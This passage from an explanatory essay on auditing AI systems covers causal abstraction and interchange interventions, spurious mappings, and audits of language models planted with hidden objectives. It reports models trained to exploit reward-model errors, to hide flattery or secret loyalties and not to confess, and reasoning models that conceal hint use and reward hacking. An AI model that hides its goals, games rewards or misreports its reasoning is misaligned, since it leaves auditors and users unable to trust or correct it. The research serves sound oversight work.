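- *Misrepresentation.* The part can be wrong about the property.

A probe tests only the first condition. The shop's network might carry information about approvals because staff write approved cases in a different style, but never use it to decide a refund. To test whether the network uses the information, the auditor has to change it and see whether the decision changes. The third condition matters because an auditor may want to report that the network treated a claim as approved when nobody had approved it.

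### Swapping part of one run into another

*Causal abstraction* makes this test precise. The auditor proposes a simple algorithm with named variables and matches each variable to a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing any of these parts has the same effect on the output as changing the matching variable.

The usual change is an *interchange intervention*. The auditor runs the network on two inputs, the base and the source, then reruns the base with one part of its activations replaced by the values from the source run. The result should match what the algorithm gives on the base when its matching variable is set to the value it takes on the source.

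A small network based on an example from Geiger and colleagues shows how this works. It takes four numbers, each 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" if the two pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal numbers or both contain different ones. The proposed algorithm has two variables: whether the first pair is equal and whether the second is. The first hidden layer of the network has four units:

- u1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and u2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
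- u3 = max(0, x3 − x4) and u4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

If x1 and x2 are equal, u1 and u2 are both 0. Otherwise, one of them is 1. The auditor therefore matches "the first pair is equal" to u1 and u2 together.

| Run | First pair | Second pair | u1, u2, u3, u4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 1, 0, 0 | Equal | Equal | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Yes |
| Source: 0, 1, 1, 0 | Different | Different | 0, 1, 1, 0 | Yes |
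| Base with u1 and u2 from the source | Different | Equal | 0, 1, 0, 0 | No |

Both original runs return "yes", but after the swap the algorithm predicts "no", and the network also returns "no". If the auditor had matched the variable to u1 alone, the swap would have changed nothing, because u1 is 0 in both runs. The network would still have returned "yes", and the test would have failed. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that this matching matters because two models can agree under every corresponding intervention without anyone knowing where the network represents each variable.

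Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and a different group had earlier studied a network trained for a harder version of the same task, and they could not find separate sets of neurons for the two variables. They found the variables after rotating the coordinates so that each new coordinate mixed many neurons. Their method, *distributed alignment search*, trains the rotation so that swaps along the new coordinates give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The usual score is *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps on new pairs of inputs where the network's output matches the algorithm's.

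In the shop's network, the auditor could copy the value of the supposed approval coordinate from an approved claim into an unapproved claim for 250. If the network uses that coordinate the way R0 uses its approval field, it should now pay the claim.

### When the mapping does the work

A researcher could translate the activations into variables with any reversible function, including a large neural network, and not just by rotating the original coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this function is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of almost any network that solves the task.

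The theorem has five assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as the set of all finite texts is. Different inputs must produce different states in every layer, and every possible output must be reachable from some state in each layer. The network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and it must solve the task.

The second and third assumptions roughly explain why the result holds. If every input leaves a different state, a sufficiently complex function can recover the exact input from the state. It can then compute what the algorithm would output after the swap and return a state that makes the network produce that output, so the swap succeeds because the function itself has computed the algorithm's output.

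Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. In their task, a sentence names two people, and one gives something to the other. For example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, for the order of the names. With a complex mapping, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% on language models whose weights were still random. These models had learned nothing, so they couldn't have been using the algorithm.

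But accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences differed from those used to train the mapping. On a second task, the researchers couldn't learn a mapping for one of the three algorithms they tried, and accuracy stayed at about 50%. The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but a limited set of examples may not be enough to find it.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still count the network as implementing the algorithm in a minimal sense, because someone with the mapping can control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every such mapping explains the network, since a good explanation should predict what a system will do in new cases. If a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces because she has learned a general method, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. An auditor can apply the same standard by building the mapping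 on some claims and testing it on claims with different staff names, products or wording, a test the mapping for Juana and Kristi would have failed.

Allowing only linear mappings removes the problem of arbitrary functions, but it isn't enough. In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues add one neuron to a language model that handles grammar correctly. The neuron holds −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the model's output.

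Let g be the value of this neuron and n the value along the direction that determines the verb. A negative n gives "is" and a positive n gives "are". "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so n is −0.5 for each in this made-up example. A linear mapping can use g + n and g − n as its coordinates instead of g and n. The auditor then swaps g + n from one sentence into the other.

| Run | g | n | g + n | g − n | Verb |
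|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "the man" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | is |
| Source: "the woman" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | is |
| Base with g + n from the source | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | are |

After the swap, the model writes "the man are". This happens because the mapping joined a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. *Parasite Features* calls such combinations parasite features. An auditor who looked only at swaps like this one would wrongly conclude that the model has a variable through which a feminine subject leads to a plural verb.

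Nobody would propose that algorithm for English, so the false result is harmless. A second example is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. One hypothesis in an existing benchmark is that language models have a variable for this carry. If so, replacing its value with "no carry" from another sum should change the answer from 91 to 81.

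Researchers couldn't locate such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B using rotations alone. A slightly more flexible linear mapping made the swaps work well. But when Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions that this mapping used, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. The variable could control the answer, but the model added almost as accurately without it. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the variable was spurious.

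This resembles the wrong "comply" verdict on C-204, because a swap test passes even though the predicate "the model carries a one" may not describe anything the model does. But anyone could read the predicate for C-204, which was a few lines of code, whereas the predicate for the carry is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### Testing auditors on models with known answers

Researchers usually don't know the right explanation of a network, so they can't tell whether a method has found it. One solution is to build networks from known programs. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns short programs, such as ones that count or sort tokens, into the weights of a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models. The compiler gives each variable its own part of the activations, so researchers can check whether an interpretability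 method recovers the variables and their interactions.

A method that works on compiled networks may fail on trained ones, which are much messier. InterpBench, a successor from 2024, trains networks instead of compiling them, but uses interchange interventions during training to make them follow a known program.

Researchers have since planted known behaviours in full language models, which is closer to an actual audit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal. They first trained it on documents describing errors supposedly made by *reward models*, programs that companies often use to score answers when training language models. One such error was preferring recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit many of these errors, and it also exploited some that appeared only in the documents.

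Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three could inspect the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, training data searches, and prompts designed to make the model reveal its goal. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and failed. Because that team lacked both the weights and the training data, the result can't show which of the two mattered more. One model and four teams are also too few to estimate how often such audits succeed.

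In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) enlarged the test and automated the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation, and secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, they trained the model either on conversations that showed it or on invented documents that described it. They used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. Each combination gave one model, for a total of 14 × 2 × 2 = 56.

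The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if a third language model judged any of the guesses correct. The researchers ran each combination of target and tools 16 times.

| Investigator's additional tool | Success rate |
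|---|---|
| A helper model writes many texts for the target to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| A helper model writes many conversations in which the target has to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many opening words that the target's answer must continue | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
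| A change to the activations intended to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't examine the target's internals. Without the helper model, they did no better than plain chat, at 34.5% to 35%. The methods could draw out useful evidence, but the investigator didn't use them well enough on its own.

Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of target. Some other internal tools did help, including the *activation oracle*, a language model that describes another model's activations in ordinary words. It beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. On targets that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%, averaged over the five internal tools. On targets that had learned from conversations, the internal tools made almost no difference.

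One of Sheshadri and colleagues' main findings is a *tool-to-agent gap*, in which a tool can produce accurate evidence without helping the investigator find the answer. The investigator sometimes used a tool too little, couldn't separate the relevant output from the noise, or failed to turn good evidence into a hypothesis. The explanation logs in the earlier examples have the same weakness in principle, because a log can contain everything needed for a verdict and still not improve audits if the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

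The success rate also depends heavily on how the researchers built the target. The best tool found 86.6% of the behaviours in one group of targets trained on documents. Its advantage largely disappeared on targets trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that developed a problem without anyone planting it.

The audit of March refunds started from a stated question, but an AuditBench investigator has to work out what to ask. It knows there is something to find, which a real auditor wouldn't, and a right answer counts even if the investigator also gives nine wrong ones. The scores therefore don't show how often an investigator would accuse a harmless model. A failed search doesn't justify a verdict of comply either, since about two-thirds of the investigations with plain chat missed a behaviour that was there.

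### A model's stated reasons

Language models can produce a record that looks much more like an explanation log. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can read it without any mapping or probe. If the shop used such a model, it might write that the receipt was valid and the purchase was 12 days old, so a refund was due. The rule-based agent's log would contain much the same facts.

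However, the rule engine wrote its log as part of the same process that selected the rule. A language model generates its reasoning as text, and nothing guarantees that the text includes what determined the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025):

1. They asked a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
2. They asked it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the file's metadata.
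3. They selected the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned using the hint.

The first three steps are a but-for test of whether the hint changed the answer. In cases where it did, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the other cases, an auditor who relied on the model's reasoning would have missed a fact that changed the decision.

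In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings where it could earn a high reward by choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. It learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of its explanations.

Both models are old, and newer ones may do better or worse. The experiment also covers only one kind of unfaithfulness, in which the reasoning leaves out a cause, but this is the kind that would mislead an auditor most easily. An auditor who reads in the model's reasoning that nobody approved a refund has a reason to investigate. But if the reasoning doesn't mention an instruction hidden in the customer's email, the auditor can't conclude that the instruction had no effect. To check, they would have to remove the instruction and run the model again, several times if its answers vary.

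Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, draw a similar conclusion about agents that use tools. They treat written reasoning as necessary but insufficient, because it is self-reported and can differ from the causes of the agent's behaviour. They recommend linking each stated intention to the action that followed, the tool's output, and the change in the agent's state, to show where what the agent did differs from what it wrote.

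Chaduvula and colleagues also compared two ways of explaining failures. *Feature attribution* scores how much each input contributed to an output. It gave stable rankings on an ordinary classification task. For agents, it could identify general traits associated with success across many runs, but it couldn't reliably show which requirement a particular run had violated. The researchers therefore had a language model read each run's trace and mark which requirements on a fixed list the agent had violated. They didn't show the model whether the run had succeeded.

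One of these requirements was that the agent consistently track the state of its task. Violations were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, and runs with a violation were 49% less likely to succeed. This is a correlation, and a difficult task could make an agent both lose track and fail, so preventing violations might not raise the success rate by as much as the difference between these runs.

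### Checking commitments against evidence

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, turn the difference between what an agent does and what it has evidence for into a fixed vocabulary. Their framework splits the user's goal into separate requirements. For every step and every requirement, it then records three things:

- whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as met (its *commitment*)
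- whether the agent's own recorded text supports this (*internal evidence*)
- whether anything returned by a tool supports it (*external evidence*)

Each of the three is either yes or no, so there are eight combinations. Suppose a language-model agent handles refunds, and one requirement is that a person has approved 250 on the case.

| Agent acts as if approved? | Support in its own text? | Support in tool output? | Label |
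|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

Suppose the case file returns "approved: 200" and the agent pays 250. The label is "ungrounded" if the agent pays without comment, and "self grounded" if it first writes "the manager has approved 250".

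Vineis and colleagues count "self grounded" as a case in which behaviour and evidence agree, which makes sense for explaining the agent because its payment matches what it wrote. For an audit of approvals, "self grounded" is almost as bad as "ungrounded", because the only evidence for the approval comes from the agent itself. Keeping the agent's own evidence separate from other evidence lets an auditor apply the stricter standard without changing the records.

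A language model proposes each commitment and piece of evidence and has to point to the place in the trace that supports it. Ordinary code rejects pointers of the wrong kind and then assigns the label. This limits what the language model can invent, but the model can still cite a real tool output and misread it. An optional check tests whether the cited text implies the requirement.

Vineis and colleagues processed 548 traces from agents that answer questions using tools such as web search. For 32 of these traces, a person built the correct report by hand. Each generated report was scored on the share of requirements, counted at every step, that it represented correctly. An entry with any error counted as wrong. Reports from the full framework scored 0.816 on average. A language model that received the same trace and had to fill in the same report in a single attempt scored 0.061, and 74%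 of its reports scored zero.

The difference is large enough that the small sample probably doesn't matter much. However, the scoring is very strict and the correct reports follow the framework's own categories, so a plain language model may understand more than 6% of a trace. The framework did worse on one set of traces, averaging 0.644. Roughly a third of its entries there contained an error, which is too many for an auditor to accept the labels unchecked.

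The study also compared written explanations based on the framework's report with a language model's direct summaries of the raw trace. A person and a language-model judge both rated 23 direct summaries for overall quality. The person gave 22% a positive rating, while the judge gave 83% a positive rating. An operator who used such a judge to check an agent's explanations could therefore approve many that a careful reader would reject.

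The framework can use only what the trace contains, as Vineis and colleagues stress. Its labels describe which evidence was available when the agent acted, so even "fully grounded" doesn't prove that the payment depended on the approval.

### Are explicit rules easier to audit?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case for using models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of an unreadable model must sometimes be wrong. If it always matched the model, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

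Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It can use more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. She compares it with a list of three rules that is about as accurate. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A defendant could check the list against his own record in a minute and notice if a clerk had entered the wrong number of prior offences.

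Rudin argues that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data has a clear structure and meaningful variables. The refund decision fits that description well. She doesn't claim that every task has such a solution, but she argues that people should look for a simple model before they accept an unreadable one.

Zachary Lipton is more sceptical about the category of interpretable models. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), he separates several meanings of "interpretable". One is *simulatability*, meaning that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. By this standard, a model's size matters more than its form, so a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network. VIPER's tree for the running robot and XCON were both far too large to work through by hand, which supports his point.

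In a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices: (Maybe) the Best of All Possible Worlds*, 1a3orn takes this argument further. The post argues that AI is hard to understand mostly because of the tasks it performs, rather than the huge tables of numbers inside neural networks, which some people blame. Recognising a dog or holding a conversation depends on an enormous number of small regularities, and any system that can do it must contain them in some form. Networks at least consist of a few simple operations repeated many times, so researchers can apply the same tools to all of them. A different design with the same abilities might be harder to study.

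Rudin and 1a3orn could both be right, because they are mostly discussing different tasks. Three rules can predict arrests about as well as a complex program partly because nobody can predict arrests very well. Nobody has written a rule set that converses like Llama 3.3 70B, so no one can compare the two for readability. Comparing the refund agent with a large language model exaggerates the advantage of rules, since most of the difference in difficulty may come from what the two systems can do. The tree and the network that both played Pong are a fairer comparison because they performed the same task. The tree was much easier to verify, although copying the network had introduced a fault.

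Lipton's argument doesn't remove that advantage either. A solver doesn't need to follow a program the way a person does, so it can prove properties of a rule set that is far too long to read. The audits of large language models produced nothing close to the proof for the corrected refund rules. At best, such an audit uncovers a behaviour, and a better investigator might still have found another.

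The most practical choice for the shop may be to combine a language model that reads customers' emails and proposes refunds with a short set of rules that blocks any payment over 200 without an approval for that amount. An auditor could then prove that the rules enforce the limit, and check the bank's records for payments that bypassed them, without understanding the model's internals. The rules would not stop the model from talking customers out of valid claims. To detect that, the auditor would need the conversations, a predicate for discouraging a valid claim, and some reason to suspect it was happening.
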